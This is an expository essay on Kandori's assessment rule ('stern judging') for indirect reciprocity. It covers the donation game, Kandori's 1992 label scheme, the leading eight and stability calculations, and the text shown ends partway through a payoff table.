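# Kandori's assessment rule for indirect reciprocity and the evidence that it promotes cooperation

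## The donation game and Kandori's assessment rule

Indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation among people who may never meet again. A person who helps others earns a good reputation, and third parties help that person in return. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, summarise the idea as "I help you and somebody else helps me". Economists care about it because so much trade now takes place between strangers, and evolutionary biologists because humans cooperate so much with non-relatives. Both groups face the problem that somebody has to decide who deserves help, and there is more than one way to decide.

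One way to assign reputations is Kandori's rule, under which an observer calls a person good for helping someone good or refusing someone bad, and bad for refusing someone good or helping someone bad. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work and call this the most effective rule for promoting cooperation through reputation. Yet *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) lists it among the rules that fail to sustain cooperation once observers disagree, and much of the subject concerns how both claims can be true.

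### The game and its dilemma

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. Two people meet once, and one of them, the donor, can help the other, the recipient. Helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. Kawakatsu and colleagues use b = 3 and c = 1 in several of their calculations. With these values, helping leaves the pair two units better off in total, but the donor loses one unit.

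The dilemma is easiest to see when each person is both donor and recipient, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* sets out the payoffs. If both help, each gets b − c, here 2. If both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the refuser gains 3. Whatever the other person does, refusing leaves you one unit better off. Two people who reason this way both refuse and get 0, when they could each have had 2.

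If the same two people met repeatedly, they could solve the problem by refusing to help a partner who had refused them. In models of indirect reciprocity, no pair meets more than once, so they cannot retaliate in this way. Uchida and Sigmund (2010), in *The competition of assessment rules for indirect reciprocity*, describe the alternative, in which Alice helps Betty, and Conny, who was not involved, later helps Alice. For this to work, Conny needs to know what Alice did and to judge whether it was good.

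Suppose Conny helps people with a good reputation and refuses people with a bad one. Alice gave up 1 to help Betty, but this earned her a good reputation, which brings her 3 when Conny helps her. Whether Alice gains overall depends on how often people know each other's reputations. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, considers donors who help anyone whose reputation they don't know, so a good reputation makes a difference only when the donor knows it. If that happens with probability q, a good reputation is worth qb on average, and helping is worthwhile when qb > c, or q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, people must know the reputations of more than a third of those they meet. This threshold is a rule of thumb from the simplest model.

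Most of the models also assume a large, well-mixed population, in which any two members are equally likely to meet. This is false of human societies, where people have neighbours and regular customers, but the assumption is useful because it removes other reasons for helping, such as the prospect of dealing with the same person again.

### Acting and assessing

Each person in such a population uses two rules. As a donor, she uses an action rule to decide whether to help the person in front of her. As an observer, she uses an assessment rule to judge somebody else who has just helped or refused. Kandori's rule is an assessment rule, so it does not by itself determine whether a donor helps.

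Nearly all of these models allow only two reputations, good and bad. An action rule specifies whether the donor helps in each of four situations (donor good or bad, recipient good or bad), so there are 16 possible action rules. Researchers mostly study three of them. Unconditional cooperators (AllC) always help, unconditional defectors (AllD) never help, and discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones, as Conny did. Some of the other thirteen rules are also sensible. For example, a donor might help anyone whenever her own reputation is bad, to repair it quickly.

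Theorists sort assessment rules by order, meaning how much the observer has to look at:

- Under a first-order rule the observer looks only at whether the donor helped. There are four such rules, and Nowak and Sigmund remark that only one makes sense, the one that counts helpers as good and refusers as bad.
- A second-order rule also takes in the recipient's reputation. That gives four cases to judge and 16 possible rules.
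- A third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation, for eight cases and 256 rules.

Combining 256 assessment rules with 16 action rules gives 4,096 strategies, most of them nonsensical, according to Sigmund. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched the whole set and found eight strategies, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation high and stable. One of them combines Kandori's rule with the discriminator's action rule. Kandori's rule is second-order, so the assessment of a donor does not depend on the donor's own past.

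It also matters whether reputation is public or private. Reputation is public if everyone holds the same opinion of a given person. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) assume this in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, as Ohtsuki and Iwasa did. The usual justification is that one observer watches each meeting and everyone else adopts that observer's verdict. Reputation is private if each observer keeps their own opinion, so Carl can consider Ann good while Dora considers her bad. Uchida and Sigmund point out that people judge the same act differently all the time, and that gossip spreads information without necessarily producing agreement.

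Finally, people make mistakes, and the models allow for two sorts. An implementation error occurs when a donor means to help and fails. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, let this error run in one direction only: a donor may lack the means to help, but nobody lacks the means to refuse. An assessment error occurs when an observer gives a donor the wrong label. Glynatsi and colleagues write it as follows. Let R be 1 if the rule prescribes "good" and 0 if it prescribes "bad", and let μ be the probability of error. The donor then comes out good with probability

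(1 − μ)R + μ(1 − R).

The chosen error rates are small. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, set both at one in a thousand, and Kawakatsu and colleagues set both at one in fifty. Even such rare errors matter, because they give some people bad reputations even when everyone means well. Without errors, discriminators who all start out good would never meet a bad person, so they would never have to decide how to treat one.

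### The rule and its rivals

Here is Kandori's rule in full. The entries give the donor's new reputation.

| | Recipient is good | Recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | good | bad |
| Donor refuses | bad | good |

The rule goes by several names. Pacheco and colleagues called it "stern-judging" when it did best in their simulations, and most later authors write "stern judging". Uchida and Sigmund call it KANDORI, after the economist Michihiro Kandori, though it simplifies the scheme of labels in Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). It is L6 in lists of the leading eight. Sigmund calls it STERN in his review, in contrast to MILD. The similarly named "judging", or L8, is a third-order rule that differs from it in one case, because under judging a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad.

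Four other rules turn up again and again as its rivals.

| Rule | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori's rule | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Staying | good | bad | unchanged | unchanged |

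Each of the first two columns has the same entry in every row. Everyone in this literature agrees that you should help good people and that refusing them is wrong, and they disagree only about bad recipients. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* describes evaluating actions toward a good recipient as easy.

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) codes each rule with two digits, one for the verdict on helping a bad recipient and one for the verdict on refusing, where 1 means good. Kandori's rule is (0,1), simple standing (1,1), shunning (0,0) and image scoring (1,0). These are the only four rules that keep the first two columns and give a fixed verdict in every case, whatever the donor's past.

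Staying is not on the list because it lets an observer give no verdict. Sasaki and colleagues proposed it in 2017, reasoning that an observer who finds a case awkward may decline to judge it. The donor then keeps her existing reputation, so her new label depends on her old one. The labels evolve exactly as they do under L7, a third-order member of the leading eight. Sasaki and colleagues still regard the two rules as different in kind, because an observer who abstains has less to watch and work out.

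Refusing to help a bad recipient is called a justified defection when the assessment rule counts the refusal as good. It is justified under Kandori's rule and simple standing, but not under image scoring or shunning. Under staying, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation.

Authors use the other term, "strict", rather loosely. For Sasaki and colleagues, the strictest rule is shunning, under which a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad label whether she helps or refuses. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* applies the word to both L6 and L8. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls Kandori's rule strict because a donor who helps a bad recipient gets a bad label. This is the sense that matters for comparing the rule with simple standing, since the two differ only in that case. Shunning is strict in this sense too. Nowak and Sigmund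 call shunning "grossly unfair", understandably, since a donor can lose her good label just by being paired with a bad recipient.

### Ann, Bob and Carl

An example shows the differences. Bob is bad because he refused to help somebody good. Ann, who is good, is the donor when she meets Bob. Later she is the recipient when she meets Carl, a good discriminator. Everyone shares the same opinions, nobody makes an error, and b = 3 and c = 1 as before. The table shows what happens to Ann in both meetings if she refuses Bob and if she helps him.

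| Rule | Ann refuses Bob: her reputation | Carl's act | Ann's total | Ann helps Bob: her reputation | Carl's act | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori's rule | good | helps | 3 | bad | refuses | −1 |
| Simple standing | good | helps | 3 | good | helps | 2 |
| Image scoring | bad | refuses | 0 | good | helps | 2 |
| Shunning | bad | refuses | 0 | bad | refuses | −1 |
| Staying | good | helps | 3 | good | helps | 2 |

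Image scoring clearly misjudges Ann. She refused to help Bob, who refuses others, exactly as a discriminator does, yet she now has a bad image like his. If Carl then refuses Ann because she is bad, he becomes bad too, as will the next discriminator who refuses Carl. Sasaki and colleagues describe a bad image under this rule as contagious. Ann can restore her good image by helping someone at her next opportunity, but until then, as Sigmund notes, she is less likely to receive help. In effect, she has punished Bob and reduced her own chance of being helped. Contagion is worse under shunning, because Carl becomes bad after meeting a bad Ann whether or not he helps her.

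Under Kandori's rule, by contrast, only the person who acted wrongly becomes bad. If Ann helps Bob, who is bad, she becomes bad and Carl refuses to help her. Carl stays good, because the rule counts refusing to help a bad person as good.

Now compare what Ann gains by refusing Bob instead of helping him. Under simple standing, shunning and staying she gains 1, the cost she saves. Under image scoring she loses 2, so a donor with an eye to her own interest will help Bob, the very person the system should be cutting off. Under Kandori's rule she gains 4. She saves the cost and also keeps the benefit that Carl would otherwise have withheld. In symbols, the incentive to refuse a bad person is c under the three middling rules, c − b under image scoring and b + c under Kandori's. (This counts only Ann's next meeting as a recipient, and it takes for granted that she meets a discriminator there.)

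So strong an incentive to turn people away is useful because unconditional cooperators, though harmless by themselves, help defectors spread. In the early simulations that Nowak and Sigmund describe, cooperation suffered occasional bursts of defection, each following a build-up of people who helped everyone. If Ann always helps, she loses only what she gives under simple standing, but under Kandori's rule she also loses her good reputation.

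Kandori's rule looks less appealing if Ann is bad at the start. She gives up nothing by refusing Bob, yet she becomes good. The same happens under simple standing, and Sigmund, who is otherwise sympathetic to both rules, rightly finds it odd. An unconditional defector earns a good name whenever he is randomly paired with another bad person. This is the main complaint of Sasaki and colleagues: where defectors are common, they look good by refusing one another and then collect help from the few discriminators around. Under staying, a bad Ann who refuses Bob remains bad, and Carl refuses her.

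### One good move in every meeting

Pacheco and colleagues attribute the rule's success to its "never being morally dubious", meaning that the donor has exactly one good move and one bad move whoever the recipient is. Under simple standing, both moves are good when the recipient is bad, so observers learn nothing about the donor from her choice. Under shunning, neither move is good when the recipient is bad. Pacheco and colleagues also stress speed, since a single good move restores anyone to the best possible standing and a single bad move takes it away. They named the rule for this pairing of "prompt forgiving and implacable punishment". A bad person under Kandori's rule can recover with any partner, by helping a good one or refusing a bad one. Under shunning or staying, she has to wait until she meets someone good.

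These advantages can't be the whole explanation, because image scoring has both and still fails. Under image scoring, every meeting also offers one good move (help) and one bad move (refuse), and one good move restores a bad reputation. The two rules differ in which move counts as good. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025) restates Kandori's rule as a test of whether the donor's decision matches the observer's own opinion of the recipient. The observer judges the donor good if she helps someone the observer considers good or refuses someone the observer considers bad, and judges her bad otherwise. Discriminators who share the observer's opinions therefore never lose their good reputation by discriminating, while donors who help bad recipients or refuse good ones lose theirs.

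The restatement also shows that an observer must have an opinion of Bob before judging Ann. That opinion depends on what Bob did and to whom, and so on back through a chain of recipients. Nowak and Sigmund see this regress as the general problem with justified defection. Binary labels make it manageable because the observer needs only Bob's current label, not his history, but a wrong label can then lead to a wrong verdict on Ann. Under image scoring, a mistake about Bob doesn't affect the verdict on Ann. Under simple standing, it can hurt her only if she refused him and the observer wrongly thinks he is good. Under Kandori's rule, it always reverses the verdict on her, whatever she did and whichever label Bob was wrongly given.

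## Kandori's 1992 theory of cooperation among changing partners

Kandori's rule simplifies a scheme that Michihiro Kandori devised for a problem in economics. Economists already knew that two people who deal with each other indefinitely can cooperate out of self-interest alone, because each can punish the other later. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that patient players of a repeated game can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. But the theorem assumes that the same people keep meeting, and much trade consists of occasional dealings with specialists. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori asked whether self-interested people can still cooperate when their partners keep changing, and how much they would need to know about each other.

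Kandori gives two answers. In one, players know only what has happened to them. In the other, each player carries a label that partners can see.

### Contagion

Suppose an even number of people pair off at random every period and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each deciding whether to help the other. They can't recognise anyone or see what happens in other pairs. Under the "contagion" strategy, each person helps until a partner refuses, and from then on refuses everybody. Pei (2023) goes through the argument for this strategy in *Lecture 16*.

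A player who cheats gains once, but the victim then stops cooperating, the victim's next partner does the same, and the refusals spread until they reach the original cheat. If players care enough about the future, this threat deters them from cheating. Wolitzky (2022) notes in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the number of players who refuse to cooperate grows exponentially at first, so the threat works even in quite large populations.

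It is harder to explain why the victim would pass the infection on. Suppose Bob refuses to help Ann in the first period. Ann knows that hardly anyone else is infected yet, so her next partner will almost certainly help. Refusing that partner would bring her an immediate gain, but it would also hasten a collapse of cooperation that would hurt her too. If she is patient, she may prefer to accept her loss and go on helping, in which case the threat meant to deter Bob is not credible.

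Kandori avoided this problem with a condition on the payoffs. When they are scaled so that mutual help is worth 1 to each player and mutual refusal 0, g is the extra gain from refusing a helper and l is the loss from helping a refuser. Kandori proved that for any g and any population size, contagion is an equilibrium even after somebody has cheated, provided that l is large enough and the players are patient enough. (In an equilibrium, nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy.) A large l makes it risky for Ann to keep helping, since she might meet someone infected. As Pei points out, l has to become implausibly large as the population grows. In the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c), so l cannot be large relative to g.

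Kandori was also dissatisfied with the result. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Kandori's complaint about "the unfortunate feature that innocent players will necessarily be punished". A little noise also destroys cooperation completely, because a single mistaken refusal eventually leads everyone to refuse permanently. Kandori suspected that this is why we seldom see such a norm.

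In 1994, Glenn Ellison fixed part of the problem by adding amnesties. All players see the same random number each period, and when it falls in a certain range, they all go back to helping. This makes victims more willing to punish, because their only reason to hold back was to slow the contagion, which an amnesty may soon end anyway. Ellison's version works for every g and l and survives small, independent mistakes, but he acknowledged that it doesn't survive a player who always refuses.

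Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that no strategy would solve this problem. If players are anonymous and each has a fixed chance, however small, of being someone who never helps, cooperation falls towards zero as the population grows, no matter how patient the other players are. Helping an anonymous stranger is like contributing to a common fund, and one more shirker makes almost no difference in a large population that already contains an unknown number of them. Recognising faces helps little in a large group unless people also tell each other who has cheated.

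### Labels that count down

Kandori's second result assumes that this information is available. Others had already summed up a stranger in one label. Robert Rosenthal and Henry Landau, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Bargaining with Reputations*, modelled bargaining between randomly paired people who knew only a single quantity about each other, their "reputation". *Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995), which was circulating before Kandori's paper came out, turned labels into a general method.

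Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, describe a method in which each player carries a label. Two partners see each other's labels before they act, and their labels and actions today determine their labels tomorrow. Players don't need to know anything about the rest of the population.

Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proved a folk theorem for infinitely large populations, using a fairly weak notion of equilibrium. Kandori proved one for finite populations using a stronger notion, in which following the scheme must be each player's best choice even after others have broken it.

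Hasker (2007), in *Social norms and choice*, writes out Kandori's scheme for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has a label of 0, 1 or 2, which is the number of periods of punishment the player still has to serve. A player with label 0 is innocent. The table shows what each player must do.

| Your label | Partner's label | You must | Partner must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | help | help |
| 0 | 1 or 2 | refuse | help |
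| 1 or 2 | 0 | help | refuse |
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | refuse | refuse |

If you do what the table prescribes, your label falls by one, or stays at 0 if it was already there. Otherwise, it goes to 2.

In this example, b = 3 and c = 1 again, and each person is both donor and recipient. Bob and Ann both have label 0. Ann helps Bob, but he refuses to help her, so he gets 3 instead of 2 and his label becomes 2. In the next period he meets Carl, who is innocent. Carl refuses to help Bob, but Bob must still help Carl, so Bob gets −1 and his label falls to 1. The same thing happens with Dora in the following period, and his label returns to 0. Compared with the 2 he would have got each period from mutual help, Bob gained 1 by cheating and then lost 3 in each of the next two periods.

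Bob has a reason to help people who refuse him, because refusing them prolongs his punishment. If he refuses Carl, he gets 0 instead of −1 now, but his label goes back to 2 and his punishment ends one period later, so he loses 3 two periods from now. He complies if 3δ² ≥ 1, where δ is the weight he puts on a payoff one period away, relative to a payoff today. This means δ must be at least about 0.58. With Hasker's own payoffs, which amount to b = 4 and c = 2, the minimum is 0.71.

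Carl has no reason to let Bob go unpunished. Refusing to help gives Carl a payoff of 3, more than he gets from an ordinary meeting. Helping would give him only 2 and change his own label to 2. His next partners would see that label and refuse to help him, so players who fail to punish are punished themselves.

Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, describes the guilty player's part as "asking for forgiveness" and says it is needed because only wrongdoers suffer under Kandori's scheme. The punisher therefore needs an immediate reward. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, explains that without one, a player who expected to meet several guilty partners in a row might be tempted to stop punishing them. So Kandori's general theorem covers only games in which a guilty player can make punishing worthwhile for the punisher. The Prisoner's Dilemma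 is one of them, since the guilty player can reward the punisher by helping.

The scheme avoids both of the problems Kandori saw in contagion. Innocent people go on helping each other while Bob is punished, and everyone can return to label 0 after any number of mistakes. Carl also doesn't have to guess how many people are cheating, as Ann did. With the payoffs above, being innocent instead of guilty at your next meeting gains you exactly 3, whether your partner is innocent (2 instead of −1) or guilty (3 instead of 0).

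A player's new label depends on the partner's label as well as on the player's own act. This matters because, if labels recorded only whether people had helped, the future reward for helping and its cost, c, would both be the same whoever the partner was. If the reward were larger than c, people would help the guilty too, and if it were smaller, they would help nobody. Wolitzky gives a general version of this argument.

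However, somebody has to keep the labels. Jindani calls this record-keeper an "information clearinghouse", and Ahn and Suominen suggest a medieval judge or a modern credit bureau. Kandori writes in his conclusion that how the information spreads is "perhaps the most important question which is unanswered by the present paper".

Hasker shows that the scheme also breaks down if people can choose their partners. A guilty player must help and accept refusal, so an innocent person gains most from being paired with her. In Hasker's example, the innocent pick first and prefer guilty partners with fewer past offences. A guilty player can then do better by cheating again, however patient she is. Her longer record leads the innocent player to avoid her, so she escapes a meeting where she would have to help and get nothing back. Kandori's proof works only if pairings don't depend on what people have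 done.

### From the countdown to two labels

In the table above, you help when your partner's label is 0 and refuse otherwise, whatever your own label is. This is the discriminator's action rule.

If the punishment lasts only one period, only the labels 0 and 1 remain. Anyone who acts as prescribed gets 0 and anyone else gets 1, regardless of the label they had before. If 0 means good and 1 means bad, this is Kandori's rule.

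One period of punishment is enough in this game if players are reasonably patient. A player who cheats, or who is guilty and refuses to submit to punishment, saves c today and loses b at the next meeting. Both kinds of player will comply if δb ≥ c, where δ is how much they value the next period relative to this one. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least a third.

Pacheco and colleagues call their two-label rule a "fixed-order reduction" of Kandori's norm, whose order they say depends on the benefit-to-cost ratio. The order varies because a player's label counts down the periods of punishment left. If punishment lasts two periods, a correct act moves a player from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the new label depends on the old one. A longer punishment requires tracking more of the player's past. The ratio presumably matters because punishment has to outweigh the gain from cheating.

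In the donation game, though, lengthening the punishment doesn't help. A player will submit to T periods of punishment only if δᵀb ≥ c, which gets harder to satisfy as T grows. The reduction therefore loses less here than the phrase "variable order" might suggest.

The assessment rule keeps the most important part of Kandori's 1992 scheme: people who punish stay in good standing, and people who fail to punish do not. Pacheco and colleagues restate the rule as a bargain in which the community treats you well if you help good people and nobody else, and punishes you if you don't. The rule also lets a bad person become good by refusing to help another bad person. This odd feature comes from Kandori's scheme too, where two guilty players who refuse each other both move a step closer to innocence.

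The two-label rule drops the count, so someone who has refused ten good people in a row is labelled the same as someone who has refused one, and one correct act clears either of them. The timing of punishment also changes. In Kandori's scheme both partners act at every meeting, so a guilty player is always refused at least once before her label improves. In the donation game only the donor acts, so a bad person may get the chance to clear her name before she next needs help, or she may be refused several times first. If the two roles are equally likely and she takes her first chance, she is refused once on average. The reduction also loses the generality of Kandori's theorem, which covers many games besides this one.

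### What the proof leaves open

Kandori proved that nobody gains by departing from the label scheme if everyone else follows it. But if everyone else always refuses to help, nobody gains by helping either, because no one will ever reward them for it.

Much harsher schemes also pass it. Wolitzky proves a folk theorem with two labels, Good and Bad, in which a single wrong act makes a player Bad forever. As long as nobody makes mistakes, nobody becomes Bad, so the harshness doesn't lower anyone's payoff.

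Some of the outcomes that a community can enforce are unattractive. Dal Bó imagines four people, a "king" who always refuses to help and three "serfs" who help everyone, including the king, as long as no one has broken this pattern. If anyone does, all the serfs stop helping for good. With Dal Bó's payoffs, the king gets 4 each period and the serfs average a third of a unit, yet no serf gains by rebelling if δ is at least 0.9. A single serf facing the king alone would never accept this. So the fact that self-interested people could sustain a norm is not much reason to favor it.

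The proof also doesn't show which equilibrium a population would reach. Kandori studied this kind of question a year later with George Mailath and Rafael Rob, though for much simpler games in which two players only need to make the same choice. According to *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Min, 2011), they found that a population whose members adjust their behaviour over time, with occasional random errors, ends up in the long run at the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. In this equilibrium, both players make the choice that is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option.

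Kandori's 1992 proof can't show whether people who started with another rule for assigning labels, such as Robert Sugden's standing, would come to use Kandori's, because it assumes that everyone already follows the same rule. Wolitzky observes that economists generally let players choose any strategy and work out which outcomes could last, while biologists take a handful of strategies and track how common each one becomes.

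## Stability proofs for populations with shared reputations

Kandori's 1992 proof covers one labelling scheme. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested every scheme with two labels, up to third order, and found the leading eight. Two years later, they examined what the successful schemes have in common.

### The search and the leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa applied two tests to each of the 4,096 combinations of assessment rule and action rule, imagining a large population in which everybody uses it. First, cooperation must be high, meaning that nearly everyone helps when mistakes are rare. Second, the action rule must be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once common, it earns more than any of the other 15 action rules that a few people might try. In the game in *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006), both members of a pair decide at the same time, but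 later analyses with one donor and one recipient give the same eight combinations.

Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, derived the eight algebraically and showed why so few combinations pass. Suppose mistakes are very rare and nearly everyone is good. Good donors must then help good recipients and stay good, or there would be little cooperation. Refusing a good recipient must make the donor bad, or she would lose nothing by refusing. Good donors must also refuse bad recipients. If they helped everyone, a bad reputation would do no harm, and nobody would give up c to avoid one.

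Bad reputations must also disappear faster than they spread. A bad person may become good when she is the donor, but when she is the recipient, a good donor who refuses to help her may become bad. She is equally likely to be in either role, so the number of bad people shrinks only if the first probability is higher than the second. If the rule always gives the same verdict in the same situation, each probability is 0 or 1, so the bad donor must be certain to become good and the good donor who refuses her must be certain to stay good. Shunning and image scoring fail this condition because, under either rule, a bad person makes one good donor bad, on average, before she becomes good again.

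Ohtsuki and Iwasa group these requirements under four headings: maintenance of cooperation, identification of defectors, punishment and its justification, and apology and forgiveness. "Apology" here means only that a bad donor must help the next good person she meets.

The requirements leave three verdicts open, all about bad recipients. The eight ways of filling them in are the leading eight. The table lists these verdicts, and its last column shows what a bad donor does when she meets a bad recipient.

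| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Bad donor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | good | bad | help |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad | help |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | refuse |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuse |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuse |
| L6 (Kandori's rule) | bad | bad | good | refuse |
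| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping would make her reputation good and refusing wouldn't, as happens under L1 and L2. Under the other six rules, everyone acts as a discriminator.

Only two of the leading eight, simple standing and Kandori's rule, are second-order, meaning that they ignore the donor's own reputation. All eight rules give a good reputation to a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, so a second-order rule must do the same for a bad donor, and only L3 to L6 do. A second-order rule must also judge both kinds of donor alike when they help a bad recipient, and only these two of the remaining four do.

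Murase and Hilbe found sixteen further combinations, the "secondary sixteen", that pass both tests if b > 2c. In these, a bad donor regains a good reputation by refusing to help a good recipient. This weakens the incentive to be good, because she can recover her reputation at her next turn as donor without incurring c. A good reputation is therefore worth only b − c to her, which exceeds c only if b > 2c, whereas the leading eight need only b > c. Murase and Hilbe proved that no other combination with fixed verdicts works, however large b is.

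The pattern also holds with three reputation labels, which describe people less crudely than two. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, added a "neutral" label and used a supercomputer to search more than thirty billion possibilities. The successful norms follow four general rules, and the behaviour of the leading eight is a special case of these rules.

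### The calculation for Kandori's rule

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search established that Kandori's rule passes the stability test. In 2025, Glynatsi and colleagues published a method for calculating by how much it passes. The method first finds the share of people with good reputations, then the value of a good reputation, and finally compares that value with the payoff a person gives up by helping.

Suppose everyone is a discriminator, everyone uses Kandori's rule, and the shared verdict on a donor is wrong with probability μ. For now, donors always manage to do what they intend. A discriminator helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, and both acts earn the verdict "good" under Kandori's rule. So whoever she meets, she comes out good unless there is an error. The good share is therefore

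h = 1 − μ.

With μ = 0.01, 99 people in 100 have a good reputation at any time. An error gives someone a bad reputation until she next acts as a donor, but it doesn't spread.

To find the worth of a good reputation, take two discriminators who are alike except that one is good and the other bad. In each round, a player is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient. Whenever these two are recipients, the good one gets b and the bad one gets nothing. When they are next donors, each gets a new reputation that doesn't depend on the old one, so the good one's advantage ends there. The number of times a person is a recipient before she is next a donor is like the number of heads before the first tail when tossing a coin, which is one on average. If V is the advantage of being good, then

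V = ½(b + V), so V = b.

For discriminators, a good reputation is worth one act of help under any rule that ignores the donor's past, including simple standing, shunning and image scoring.

Now consider a donor facing a good recipient. If she helps, she pays c and comes out good with probability 1 − μ. If she refuses, she comes out good only by mistake, with probability μ. Helping raises her chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ, so it pays when

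(1 − 2μ)b > c.

If the recipient is bad, refusing saves the donor c and raises her chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. This case therefore adds no condition, and the stability of discriminators under Kandori's rule depends on a single inequality.

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, had already found this condition for second-order rules. They call 1 − 2μ the "social resolution" because it measures how well a population can tell good from bad. It is 1 if there are no errors and 0 if people assign labels by tossing a coin. The condition has the same form as Sigmund's rule of thumb, q > c/b, but uses the accuracy of reputations instead of q, the probability of knowing them.

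With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, the left side is 4.9 and the right side is 1. A donor who helps a good recipient gains 3.9 more than she would by refusing. Discriminators would remain stable until 40% of verdicts were wrong.

### The same calculation for the rivals

Under simple standing, a discriminator's acts are also always judged good, so the good share is again 1 − μ. The condition for helping good recipients is the same. The rules differ when the recipient is bad. Under simple standing, both helping and refusing are then judged good, so a donor who helps loses c with no effect on their reputation.

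Under shunning, a discriminator comes out good if she meets a good recipient and bad if she meets a bad one, apart from errors. The good share therefore satisfies

h = (1 − μ)h + μ(1 − h),

and the solution is one half for any μ above zero. It seems strange that the size of the error rate makes no difference to the outcome, but it does affect the speed. If everyone starts out good and μ = 0.01, the good share takes about 35 turns per person as donor to fall halfway from 1 to one half. If errors are rarer, the decline is slower but goes just as far.

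Discriminators are still stable under shunning. Helping a good recipient benefits the donor as before, and helping a bad one loses the donor c with no return. But at any time half the population is bad and gets no help, so people earn about half of what they could. This is why Ohtsuki and Iwasa needed a test for cooperation as well as one for stability.

The good share is also one half under image scoring, for the same reason, but here discriminators aren't stable. Observers ignore the recipient's reputation, so helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ whoever the recipient is. A donor therefore gains by helping everyone, including bad recipients, if (1 − 2μ)b is larger than c, and by helping no one if it is smaller. No values of b and c give donors a reason to help the good and refuse the bad. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, had already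 concluded that with errors, image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity, while standing can.

The table gives the results for b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.01.

| Rule | Good share | Gain from helping a good recipient | Gain from refusing a bad recipient | Discriminators stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori's rule | 0.99 | 3.9 | 5.9 | yes |
| Simple standing | 0.99 | 3.9 | 1 | yes |
| Shunning | 0.50 | 3.9 | 1 | yes |
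| Image scoring | 0.50 | 3.9 | −3.9 | no |

Discriminators can't be stable under any of the other twelve second-order rules, because refusing a good recipient would give a donor at least as good a reputation as helping him would. So they are stable under three of the sixteen rules, and only two of those keep nearly everyone's reputation good.

Making observers forgive refusals at random partly repairs image scoring. Under a variant called generous scoring, observers call every helper good and call a refuser good with probability 1 − c/((1 − 2μ)b), which is about 0.8 here. Glynatsi and colleagues show that helping and refusing then give the same payoff, so no other action rule does better than the discriminator's. But none does worse either, so discriminators have no advantage that would stop another action rule from spreading by drift.

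### What strictness adds

Kandori's rule is stricter than simple standing, but discriminators are stable over the same range of b, c and μ under both rules. The share of people with good reputations is also the same, as is what people earn when everyone discriminates. The rules differ only in the column for bad recipients, where a donor who helps instead of refusing loses 5.9 under Kandori's rule and 1 under simple standing. The gap of 4.9 is (1 − 2μ)b, the value of the reputation that the donor can expect to lose.

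Strictness therefore lowers a player's payoff by (1 − 2μ)b when they help a bad person. Among the common action rules, this affects only unconditional cooperators, because discriminators never help bad people and unconditional defectors never help anyone.

The appendix by Glynatsi and colleagues gives formulas for the payoff of a rare mutant, someone who uses a different action rule, in a population of discriminators. The next table applies these formulas to the same example. Each figure is the average payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient.

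| Rule | Discriminator | Unconditional defector | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori's rule | 3.960 | 0.099 | 3.901 |
| Simple standing | 3.960 | 0.099 | 3.950 |

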